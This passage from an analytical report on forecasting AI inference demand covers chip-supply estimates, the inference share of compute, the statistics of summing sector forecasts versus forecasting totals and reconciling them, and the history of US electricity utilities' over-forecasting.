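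The article bases its warning of a near shortage on growth rates. The computing power of the world's chips grows about 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. In the article's model, token output for a fixed AI model and prompt length also grows about 3.4-fold. Token volumes, both at Google and across all providers, had been growing about 10-fold a year. If those trends continued, the fraction of capacity in use would nearly triple each year, rising from 8% to 100% in about two and a half years. The researchers expect trouble sooner for long coding sessions, partly because their extrapolation from software engineers goes as high as 4 billion output tokens a second. But that extrapolation assumed 25 input tokens for each output token, and at that ratio the chips could produce 6 billion.

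The 3.4-fold growth rate assumes a fixed AI model, while the 10-fold rate counts tokens from models of every size. Providers did serve 10 times as many tokens, so the difference must have come from smaller models, better software, busier chips or a larger share of computing power used for inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the extra tokens or how much longer prompts became, and that price changes also affected demand.

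In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI trend line, fitted to sales since 2022, gave 3.3-fold. Over four years, the earlier rate would multiply sales by 119 and the later one by 39. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. A forecast of agentic capacity based on computing power alone would have been about 43% too low after one year.

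Chip counts are fairly reliable. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, although single revisions can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in March 2026 the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was cut from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after the company disclosed volumes. The time buyers need to install chips is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, meaning chips with the same total computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

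### The inference share

The May 2026 estimate doesn't apply an inference share because it treats every chip it counts as serving users. Those chips held about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the result is the same as counting all chips and assigning 40% of their computing power to inference, provided older chips produce as many tokens per unit of computing power. A forecaster who wants a better figure than 40% has to estimate it from company disclosures, spending reports and guesses.

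The share of AI compute used for inference depends on what counts as inference. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Third-party estimates put these systems at about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Ranking an Instagram feed is technically inference, but it produces no tokens and answers no request that a sector model would include. If the inference share includes this work, a forecaster who multiplies that share by tokens per chip will overestimate the tokens available.

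What counts as inference is also ambiguous inside AI companies. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 33% of its compute in 2024 to serve customers, 20% to generate training data with existing models, 2% for monitoring and 1% for AI that assists researchers. All four uses involve running trained models, so the inference share is 33% if it includes only serving customers and 56% if it includes all of them. The 33% is also a rough figure. Dean checked it against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated 100 billion words a day in February 2024, but the two are consistent only if output had risen to 1.6 trillion tokens a day by the end of the year.

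OpenAI has disclosed that it rented 0.2 GW of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. The total probably excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%. Those chips are all used for inference, so if OpenAI used 33% of its own compute for inference, including them would raise the combined share to (33 + 25) ÷ 125, or 46%.

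Spending offers another way to estimate the share. In late 2025 Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year's revenue was $4.5 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, or about $6.7 billion. If serving customers cost half of revenue, it took about a third of the bill, close to Dean's figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was heading for about $6 billion a quarter, while its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion at the end of March and nearly $45 billion by May. If revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, serving customers would cost $5 billion under the same assumption, more than 80% of the compute bill. Cloud partners run some of the models that Anthropic sells, so 80% is too high. But Anthropic's inference share still rose unless the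 cost of serving customers fell to about a fifth of revenue.

Dean forecasts that the share of compute the leading AI company uses to serve customers will fall from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 and 13% by late 2027, as the company diverts chips to automated research. He calls this a best guess, and it depends on AI taking over much of AI research in 2027. McKinsey and the UK government project that the inference share across the whole economy will rise, to 60% in 2030 and 57–71% in 2035 respectively. Both could be right, because Dean's figures cover only one company. If that company held 20% of the world's AI compute and served customers with 13% of it, while everyone else used 70% for inference, the world share would be 59%.

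A plausible range for the share used for inference is therefore 30% to 70%. The table applies this range to the whole chip stock at the end of 2025, scaling up the May estimate on the assumption that older chips are equally productive. The figures are in billions of output tokens per second and assume every inference chip is fully busy.

| Inference share | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
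|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 25 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 35 | 10.5 | 0.9 |

Raising the share used for inference from 30% to 70% multiplies the estimate by 2.3, while changing the prompt length multiplies it by 40. Capacity growing 3.4-fold a year takes about eight months to grow 2.3-fold, so an error of that size matters more to someone buying chips for next spring than to someone roughly estimating how many tokens the world could produce in 2030.

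Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. With a share of 30% to 70%, inference would take 9 to 21 GW of that. Electricity planners also need the share to get from a sector forecast of inference demand to the total for AI. Even a good forecast of 10 GW for inference would give a total of 33 GW with a share of 30% and 14 GW with a share of 70%.

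### Forecasting the chips themselves

An estimate for a future year also needs a forecast of chip production. Dean projected in April 2025 that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He got this growth rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in production. He expected advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory to limit production.

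Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of chips sold is 20 million. His power forecast was much less accurate, at 15 GW against Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 GW. He allowed 750 watts of data-centre power for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,500. Disclosures from OpenAI, the only large company that has published its power use, imply about 1,100.

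Longer-range forecasts diverge more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 GW of AI compute by 2031. It reports that the AI 2027 team projected 435 GW by 2030 but expects slower growth in its forthcoming work. In the *Compute Forecast* projection, yearly growth falls from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, can supply a limited number of them.

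### London Economics' check on utility forecasts

Analysts can also use chip supply to test forecasts based on customer requests. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applied this test to forecasts by US utilities and grid operators. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that has fought utilities' plans for gas plants and pipelines, commissioned the paper, so it had an interest in showing that the forecasts were too high.

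The consultants added up data-centre forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was a choice. Forecast demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of about 57 GW. They then estimated how many AI chips would draw that additional power, assuming that each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, would use about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 in 2030. For supply, they started from the 3.85 million data-centre processors shipped in 2023 and applied growth rates from industry forecasts, averaging 10.7% a year. On those assumptions, the world's new chips from 2025 to 2030 could draw only 63 GW, and US data centres would need more than 90% of them. Because the United States accounted for slightly less than half of chip demand, the consultants judged the forecasts not credible.

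The arithmetic is sound, but the growth rate was far too low. Most of the forecasts behind it cover the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones and cars. AI chip production could grow much faster than the industry as a whole by taking capacity from other products. Dean estimates that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

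Epoch AI lists chips sold by quarter and the rated power of each type. The table below compares that record with the consultants' assumptions, in gigawatts of new demand worldwide. For comparability, rated chip power is multiplied by 2.03, the allowance for other equipment that the consultants' assumptions imply. The later cut in Trainium2 numbers is spread evenly, and sales in the last quarter of 2025, for which the data are incomplete, are assumed to match the third quarter's.

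| Year | London Economics International | Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 14.6 |

The consultants' starting figure of 3.85 million chips was too high, probably because it included many smaller processors. The sales data show only 1.3 million Nvidia AI chips in 2023. By 2025, faster growth than they forecast had more than offset this error. The total power of new chips rose about 85% that year, while the consultants had assumed 11% growth in chip numbers and about 3% annual growth in power per chip. Their 2023 baseline for power per chip appears to be the 700-watt H100, but Nvidia's best-selling chip in the third quarter of 2025 was rated at 1,400 watts.

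For 2026 the evidence is less direct. If computing power sold grew 2.5-fold and energy efficiency improved 1.35-fold, the power needed by new chips would again grow by about 85%, to 27 GW. The total for 2025 and 2026 would be about 42 GW, two-thirds of what London Economics International expected the world to add by 2030. As a separate check, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026. At the 960-watt rating of the 2025 model, they would draw about 1.6 GW with their supporting equipment. London Economics International's assumptions for 2026 allow about 2.2 GW a quarter for all the world's chip makers combined.

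With the supply figure corrected, chip supply could rule out the forecasts only if AI chip sales stopped growing almost at once. Starting from 14.6 GW in 2025 and keeping the consultants' 10.7% growth, the world would add about 115 GW by 2030, and the US forecasts would need 57 GW, or half of it. If sales never grew again, they would need 65%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That is well above the share the consultants inferred from Nvidia's revenue and the location of existing data centres. Scaling up the 57 GW to include the 23% of the power sector that the forecasts leave out would raise it to about 74 GW, which is 64% of global supply with 10.7% growth and 84% with none.

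The utilities may still have forecast too much demand. Purchased chips don't draw power until someone finds a site with a grid connection. The consultants' other arguments, such as that developers ask several utilities to serve the same project, don't depend on chip numbers.

### What a chip count cannot measure

Chip counts are most useful for estimating an upper limit on AI use. Epoch AI's figures imply that the Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could process 170 to 470 quadrillion tokens a month if they ran only inference, without pause. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 120 quadrillion a month for 2030 is therefore physically possible, but the limit is too high to help judge whether it is likely. Upper limits are more useful for heavy work with large models, where use is closer to capacity. They can also rise without new chips, because a company can free up capacity by switching users to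 a smaller model or postponing research.

Chip counts don't measure unmet demand, because a provider with a long waiting list and one with exactly enough customers can own the same number of chips and run them equally hard. Evidence of a shortage has to come from prices and rationing. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. Investment is a poor substitute for this evidence. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios notes that some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity.

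The stock of chips also doesn't show who uses them. The best breakdowns go only as far as the company that owns or rents the hardware, and even those are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute available. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which uses some of it to run Google's own models for companies and rents some to customers for their own purposes. The data wouldn't distinguish a hospital group from a video-game studio that rented the same number of chips.

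## When adding up sectors beats forecasting the total: statistical theory

Chip counts don't show which industries use AI, so anyone who needs a breakdown has to forecast each industry. The sum of those forecasts may not be the best forecast of the total, though. Econometricians have argued about this since 1960, when Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches published *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) summarizes their argument that detailed data contain more errors, so a forecast made directly from the total may be more accurate. Few economists expected this. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009), a reply to Grunfeld and Griliches, quotes Robert Solow's remark that "the belief in disaggregation" was one of the profession's deep-seated prejudices.

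Orcutt, Watts and Edwards (1968), in *Data Aggregation and Information Loss*, argued that adding up data before analysing them loses a substantial amount of information. Edwards and Orcutt's *Should Aggregation Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) extended the argument to cases in which the parts behave differently.

Either method can be more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose software firms use 1 trillion tokens a day and offices use 5 trillion, and that use grows fourfold a year in software and by half in offices. The total rises from 6 to 11.5 trillion in the first year. Extending that growth rate for two more years gives a forecast of 42 trillion, while extending each sector separately gives 81 trillion, which is correct. The forecast from the total is too low because the total hides software's faster growth. Now suppose a survey wrongly credited half of software's starting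 use to offices. Software then seems to have grown eightfold, and the sector forecasts add up to 270 trillion. The forecast from the total is still 42 trillion, because the survey's mistake did not change the total.

Most of the later studies that Hyndman and colleagues review favoured adding up forecasts of the parts, for quantities as different as company profits, telephone demand and economic growth in 18 countries. One found that this method is better unless data for the smallest parts are missing or unreliable. That exception matters for AI because surveys disagree widely about how many companies use it.

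### How correlation limits the gain

Adding up sectors reduces error only to the extent that mistakes in different sectors offset each other. Grunfeld and Griliches proposed a criterion for choosing between adding up sectors and forecasting the total. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989) generalized it in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* to allow for errors correlated across sectors.

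The effect of correlation is easiest to see with equal sectors. Suppose a forecaster divides the total into n sectors of size x. Each sector forecast has an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two sectors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus all the covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the error of the total has a variance of nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Taking the square root and dividing by the size of the total, nx, gives:

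**Relative error of the total = (σ ÷ x) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)**

The first term is the relative error of one sector, and the second is the factor by which adding up reduces it:

| Correlation of errors | 10 sectors | 55 sectors | Unlimited sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If sector errors are independent, splitting demand into more sectors keeps reducing the forecast error. But with a correlation of 0.5, going from ten sectors to the 55 industries that Harding and Moreno-Cruz used would reduce the error by only about 4%, and no number of sectors could bring it below 71% of a single sector's error.

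Whether the sum is better than a direct forecast also depends on how accurate the direct forecast is. If each of ten sector forecasts is typically wrong by 50%, their sum is typically wrong by 16% when errors are independent, 37% at a correlation of 0.5 and 45% at 0.8. A direct forecast that is typically wrong by 40% would therefore be less accurate than the sum in the first two cases and more accurate in the third. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.6.

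Real sectors differ in size, which weakens the cancellation further. If software accounts for half of all use and nine other sectors share the rest equally, the factor for independent errors rises from 0.32 to 0.53. Ten sectors of these sizes give about as much cancellation as three or four equal ones.

Usage in different sectors can be highly correlated without the forecast errors being highly correlated. If two industries adopt AI in step and a forecaster correctly predicts the common cause, the remaining errors can be independent. Hyndman and colleagues cite a study of artificial pairs of series in which adding up worked especially well when the two series were highly correlated.

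### Errors that AI sectors share

Sector errors have offset each other in some US energy forecasts, but AI sector models share more inputs. Compute per token and utilisation depend mostly on chips, models and data centres rather than on the industry that sends the request. Like an error in chip speed in Garland and Heneghan's model, an error in either input does not shrink as sectors are added.

Tokens per task differ between industries but can change across industries at the same time. If developers release models that reason for longer before answering, tokens per task rise in both law firms and hospitals. A fall in price similarly encourages adoption and heavier use everywhere.

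For moderate errors, the correlation between sectors' errors is roughly the share of each sector's error variance that comes from shared inputs. Suppose adoption, tasks per user, tokens per task, compute per token and utilisation are equally uncertain and their errors are independent. If only the last two are common to all sectors, the correlation is 0.4, and adding up ten sectors reduces the error to 68% of a single sector's. If errors in tokens per task are also common, the correlation is 0.6 and the error falls only to 80%. In Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers, tokens per person accounted for almost nine-tenths of the variance. If the same were true of every sector and all sectors shared that error, the correlation would be about 0.9, and adding up ten sectors would remove only 5% of the error. A correlation above 0.5 therefore seems likely for AI, although measuring it would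 take a long record of sector forecasts and outcomes.

The choice of method also depends on the unit being forecast. A sector model can estimate demand in tokens without figures for compute per token or utilisation, but it needs both to estimate chips or gigawatts. A supply-share estimate needs them for tokens but not for chips. A supply-share forecast of the gigawatts that inference will draw therefore avoids two of the largest errors shared across sectors in a sector model, though it can't detect unmet demand.

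Shared errors have little effect on estimates of each sector's share. If every sector uses twice as many tokens as expected, software's share of the total is unchanged. A forecaster could therefore estimate the total from chip supply and divide it using shares from a sector model, which statisticians call top-down forecasting. Hyndman and colleagues prove that this method gives biased sector forecasts even when the forecast of the total is unbiased, because one fixed set of shares can't be right for every mix of sectors.

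### Biases that detail introduces

The correlation formula assumes that errors average zero. If every sector forecast is 20% too low on average, the sum is also 20% too low on average, and adding more sectors only narrows the spread around the wrong number. Several common features of sector models cause this kind of bias.

Adding up sectors gives too low a total when the list of uses is incomplete. A forecaster who listed AI's uses industry by industry in 2022 would probably have left out coding agents that run for hours. Finer categories don't solve the problem if they only subdivide work that people already give to AI. Extrapolating total demand partly avoids the problem, because past growth includes demand from new uses.

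If a forecast for a nearby year uses eventual adoption rates, it overestimates demand in every sector and therefore in total. Applying the heaviest users' habits to everyone has the same effect, as in Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers.

Double counting also inflates the sum. A programmer at a bank may appear under both software and finance. In the two-sector example at the start of this reference, software's 1 million users accounted for 5 trillion of the 6 trillion tokens. If a quarter of those users worked for banks and a forecaster counted that quarter again in a new finance sector, the total would be 21% too high. Utilities face the same risk with data centres. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues, 2025), a report by power-system planners, warns that a growth forecast based on economic indicators can overlap with a list of known new customers.

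They also point out that planners must work out how local peaks relate to the system's peak. Adding up separate peaks overstates the combined peak because they occur at different times. If offices need 100 megawatts for AI in the morning, consumers need 100 megawatts in the evening, and each group needs half as much at the other's peak, the combined peak is 150 megawatts, while the separate peaks add up to 200.

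Multiplying the median value of each input gives a result below the mean, as the calculation with five uncertain inputs showed. Adding sectors does not correct this. Suppose each sector forecast is a median with a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average outcome in each sector is then 27% above the forecast. As the number of independent sectors grows, the total tends towards 27% above the sum of the medians, so that sum becomes almost certain to be too low.

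Double counting and exaggerated adoption inflate a sector-by-sector forecast, which can offset the demand it misses by leaving out some uses. Counting every token twice doubles the total, and assuming full adoption when the true rate is 25% quadruples it. The missed demand has no such limit, and new uses have more time to appear by 2035 than by 2028. Omissions are therefore the more serious danger in long-range forecasts, while double counting and exaggerated adoption matter more in the next year or two.

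### Making the two levels agree

In forecast reconciliation, forecasters predict both the total and its parts, then adjust all the numbers until the parts add up to the total. Hyndman and colleagues proposed choosing the consistent set of numbers with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original forecasts. For a total divided into m sectors, their method, known as ordinary least squares (OLS), splits the gap between the total forecast and the sum of the sector forecasts equally among the m + 1 forecasts.

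Suppose a direct forecast gives 4 trillion tokens a day, while sector forecasts give 5 trillion for software and 1 trillion for offices. The method closes the 2 trillion gap by raising the total and lowering each sector by two-thirds of a trillion. The total becomes 4.67 trillion, with 4.33 trillion for software and 0.33 trillion for offices. The office forecast falls by 67% and the software forecast by 13%, because the method ignores both the size of a sector and the reliability of its forecast. With ten sectors, the total would move by only an eleventh of the gap.

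Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, developed the minimum trace (MinT) method, which takes each forecast's reliability into account. It uses the variances and covariances of past forecast errors to find the adjustment that minimizes the sum of the error variances. When errors are independent, each forecast is adjusted in proportion to its error variance to close the gap between the total and the sum of the sectors. If the typical error is 0.5 trillion for the total, 1.5 trillion for software and 0.3 trillion for offices, the reconciled figures are about 4.2, 3.3 and 0.9 trillion. Almost all of the adjustment now falls on software, the least certain forecast.

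*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes MinT as the current state of the art for reconciling single-number forecasts, and explains that forecasters can extend it to whole probability distributions. But MinT assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, call this a very strong requirement, because it implies that each forecast already reflects all the useful information in the history of every series. They argue that much of the benefit of reconciliation may come from combining forecasts based on different information, and show that combining can help even when the forecasts already add up. For AI, this means a supply-share estimate is worth adding to a sector model because it draws on different evidence, such as company accounts instead of surveys.

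### Tests on real data

Hyndman and colleagues tested their method on Australian domestic tourism, using quarterly survey data on nights away from home. They divided the total by purpose of travel, then by state or territory, then into capital cities and other areas. They forecast up to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the outcome.

| Level | Top-down | Adding up the parts | Reconciled (OLS) |
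|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 purposes of travel | 16.2 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| 28 groups by purpose and state | 41.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| 56 groups by purpose and area | 50.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |

The choice of method hardly affected accuracy for the total but mattered a great deal for the parts. Adding up the parts predicted the total better one quarter ahead (5.7% error against 6.3%) but worse eight quarters ahead (7.4% against 6.9%). The researchers concluded that their method outperformed existing ones, but on these data they found no statistically significant difference between reconciling the forecasts and adding them up.

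Semiconductor sales are a closer comparison for AI. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) uses monthly world sales in 110 product categories to make forecasts one month ahead for the 68 months from January 2018 to August 2023. It tests ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Gaussian process regression, three statistical methods that forecast a series from its own past. The table converts the paper's results for total sales into typical errors (root mean squared error) in billions of dollars.

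| Method | Direct forecast | Sum of categories | Reconciled (MinT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.72 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.06 | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| Gaussian process regression | 1.75 | 1.89 | 1.76 |

Compared with forecasting the total directly, adding up the category forecasts made the error 19.3% larger with ARIMA and 7.8% larger with Gaussian process regression. It made the error 2.4% smaller with exponential smoothing, but only because that method forecast the total poorly. The direct ARIMA forecast was more accurate than every summed or MinT forecast of the total. MinT did better across the whole set of series, reducing error by an average of 1.9%, 4.9% and 1.4% for the three methods.

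*Hierarchical Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2022) found that reconciliation also improved overall accuracy for Australian GDP. These results and the semiconductor tests support using reconciliation to make forecasts consistent with one another and usually slightly more accurate. But gains of a few percent are small compared with the uncertainty in AI demand, which is often a factor of several.

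### Reconciliation with a few years of history

MinT needs a record of past errors to estimate p(p + 1) ÷ 2 variances and covariances for p series, a number that grows quickly as series are added. A model with ten sectors and a total has 66 to estimate, while a quarterly record of AI use from the beginning of 2023 to the autumn of 2026 contains 15 observations.

Steinmeister and Pauly simulated histories of this length. With 15 related series and 15 observations, four of them held back for testing, MinT still reduced the average error, helped by a statistical correction that shrinks uncertain covariances towards zero. In a simulation with 510 series and 30 to 90 observations, it instead raised errors by an average of 0.7% with exponential smoothing and 2.2% with ARIMA, and by 7.5% and 10.5% for the smallest series. Reconciling small groups of series in turn, which requires far fewer estimates,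 gave better results. A model with ten sectors would therefore be safer than one with hundreds of industries and uses.

The length of the forecast is a harder obstacle than the number of sectors. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) notes that forecasters can't always estimate the covariances for long horizons. Fifteen quarters of data give some idea of the errors in one-quarter forecasts, but nobody can score a five-year forecast made in 2023 until 2028. Errors over one quarter may also come from causes such as a delayed product launch, while errors over five years depend more on prices and the length of tasks.

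OLS needs no history, so forecasters could use it for AI now, but it would adjust small sectors as much as large ones. They could also choose the variances by judgement, as in the example with software and offices. Hyndman and colleagues allow the original forecasts to be judgemental too. The result would be only as good as those judgements, but writing them down would show how much the forecaster trusts each forecast.

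All of these methods treat the gap between the forecast total and the sum of the sector forecasts as error. If part of the gap is unmet demand, averaging the two figures would hide a shortage. Before reconciling them, a forecaster has to make both measure the same quantity, either by adding an estimate of unmet demand to the supply-based total or by capping the sector sum at what the chips can serve.

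## How electricity utilities' long-range forecasts turned out

Electricity forecasters, unlike AI forecasters, have a long record of past errors to learn from. US utilities have published ten- and twenty-year forecasts since the 1970s, and researchers have compared many of them with what customers later used. Utilities often made these forecasts by adding up demand from different customer groups, much as a sector model adds up demand from different industries.

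### Integrated resource plans and forecasting methods

Many US utilities publish an integrated resource plan (IRP), a long-range plan for meeting expected demand with power plants, purchased power and programmes that help customers use less. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) traces these plans to the 1970s, when planners began to treat energy efficiency as an alternative to new plants. About 30 states now use them, according to a presentation by Carvallo and colleagues. Most states require regulated utilities to file one every one to five years, according to *Best Practices in Integrated Resource Planning* (Synapse Energy Economics and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory).

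Each plan starts from a load forecast, which projects electricity use for up to 20 years. It usually covers energy, the total that customers use in a year, and peak demand, the most they draw at any moment. Peak demand determines how many plants the utility needs. A utility can overestimate energy and underestimate peak demand, or the reverse.

The simplest forecasting method extends a past growth rate. At 7% a year, for example, demand doubles in about ten years. Regression, a statistical method, estimates from past data how electricity use changes with population, employment, weather and price. An end-use model counts equipment instead. If 60% of a million households own an air conditioner that uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, air conditioning takes 1.2 terawatt-hours. Hybrid models, known in the industry as statistically adjusted end-use models, combine the two approaches:

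**Electricity use = customers × sum over appliances of (s × e × b)**

Here, s is saturation, the share of customers who own the appliance, and e is the electricity one appliance uses. The forecaster estimates b, an adjustment for behaviour, from past data. In a sector model of AI demand, saturation corresponds to adoption, and electricity per appliance corresponds to compute per task. To forecast factory demand, utilities usually ask their largest customers how much electricity they expect to use.

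### The NERC fan

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, combined utilities' own forecasts into a national one every year. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from the US government's renewable energy laboratory, lists the growth that utilities expected over the following ten years:

| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year |
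|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1987 | 2.1% |

Nelson and Peck (1985) found in *The NERC Fan* that NERC's forecasts were systematically too high. The title describes how successive forecasts fan out on a chart, each lower than the one before. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) reported in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that the forecasts had been too high since the series began in 1974, and that forecasters had lowered the growth rate every year.

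The 1977 forecast of 5.7% growth a year implied that demand would rise by 74% in ten years. NREL reports that demand in the 1980s grew about half as fast as the 6% a year that some forecasters had expected. At 3% a year, demand would have risen by 34% in ten years, and the 1977 forecast would have been about 30% too high. A utility that had built enough plants to meet that forecast would have had nearly a quarter of its capacity to spare. Adding up the forecasts of many utilities did not remove the error, because most of them had made the same mistake.

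Analysts disagree about why the forecasts were wrong. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the error to an unexpected economic slowdown, combined with either higher electricity prices that lasted longer than expected or customers responding to price more strongly than forecasters had recognised. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, doubts that price explains much, because after inflation electricity cost little more than it had in 1970 and much less than in 1960. He gives more weight to appliance standards, better consumer information and separate meters for apartments, which gave tenants a reason to use less electricity.

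The two accounts can be reconciled. Electricity became cheaper during the 1960s, so forecasters who extended that decade's growth in demand were implicitly assuming that prices would keep falling. Demand could then fall short of their forecasts even if prices just stopped falling.

### The Washington default

The Pacific Northwest made the same mistake on a smaller scale, at great expense. The region's electricity demand had grown 7% a year for two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and forecasters assumed that growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of publicly owned utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants.

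According to Martorelli (2022) in the magazine Financial History, the region's utility trade group added up the individual forecasts of more than 115 customers of the federal power agency and did no rigorous modelling of its own. In 1974 this method forecast average demand of 19,199 megawatts for 1981–82. In 1977, when work on the plants was already under way, the group cut the forecast to 17,789 megawatts, a reduction larger than the output of a typical large reactor.

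The Supply System had borrowed $2.25 billion for the fourth and fifth plants on behalf of 88 utilities. Justice Brachtenbach of the Washington Supreme Court estimated that repaying this with interest would cost about $7.2 billion. The Supply System cancelled both plants in 1982. In June 1983 the court ruled that Washington's public utility districts and cooperatives had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts backing the bonds. That summer the utilities stopped paying, and the Supply System defaulted. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*, a timeline, reports that bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. Only one of the five plants operated, and some customers in the region still pay for the others in their electricity bills.

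The forecast was only one cause. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, lists faulty forecasts alongside management blunders and huge cost overruns. But the utilities would have had little reason to order the last two plants if the forecast had been accurate. The overruns made the mistake more expensive, and the court's ruling moved much of the cost from electricity customers to bondholders.

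The Northwest Power and Conservation Council now uses separate models for homes, businesses, industry and irrigation, linked to a model of electricity prices, according to its documents. Growing demand raises the cost of electricity, which affects demand, so the Council forecasts the two together. The 1974 sum of customer forecasts had no such link, although new reactors would raise the prices those customers paid.

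### Twelve western utilities, 2003 to 2014

Carvallo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory believe their study was the first to compare many utilities' long-range plans with outcomes. They compared plans filed between 2003 and 2007 with electricity use up to 2014 for the 12 largest utilities on the western grid, excluding California's three big investor-owned companies, which plan under different rules. Where a utility had listed expected savings from efficiency programmes separately, the researchers subtracted them from the forecast, because actual use already reflects such savings.

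The table combines their main results. Growth rates are annual averages. The cumulative error is the sum of the yearly errors divided by the electricity customers actually used.

| Utility | Energy growth, forecast | Energy growth, actual | Cumulative energy error | Peak growth, forecast | Peak growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | +19% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
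| Avista | 1.7% | −0.1% | +17% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | +13% | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| Sierra Pacific | 1.4% | −0.9% | +12% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Idaho Power | 1.4% | −0.1% | +10% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Public Service Co. of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | +7% | 1.9% | −0.8% |
| Public Service Co. of Colorado | 1.8% | −0.4% | +6% | 2.1% | −0.5% |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | +6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
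| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | +6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Seattle City Light | 1.1% | 0.2% | +5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
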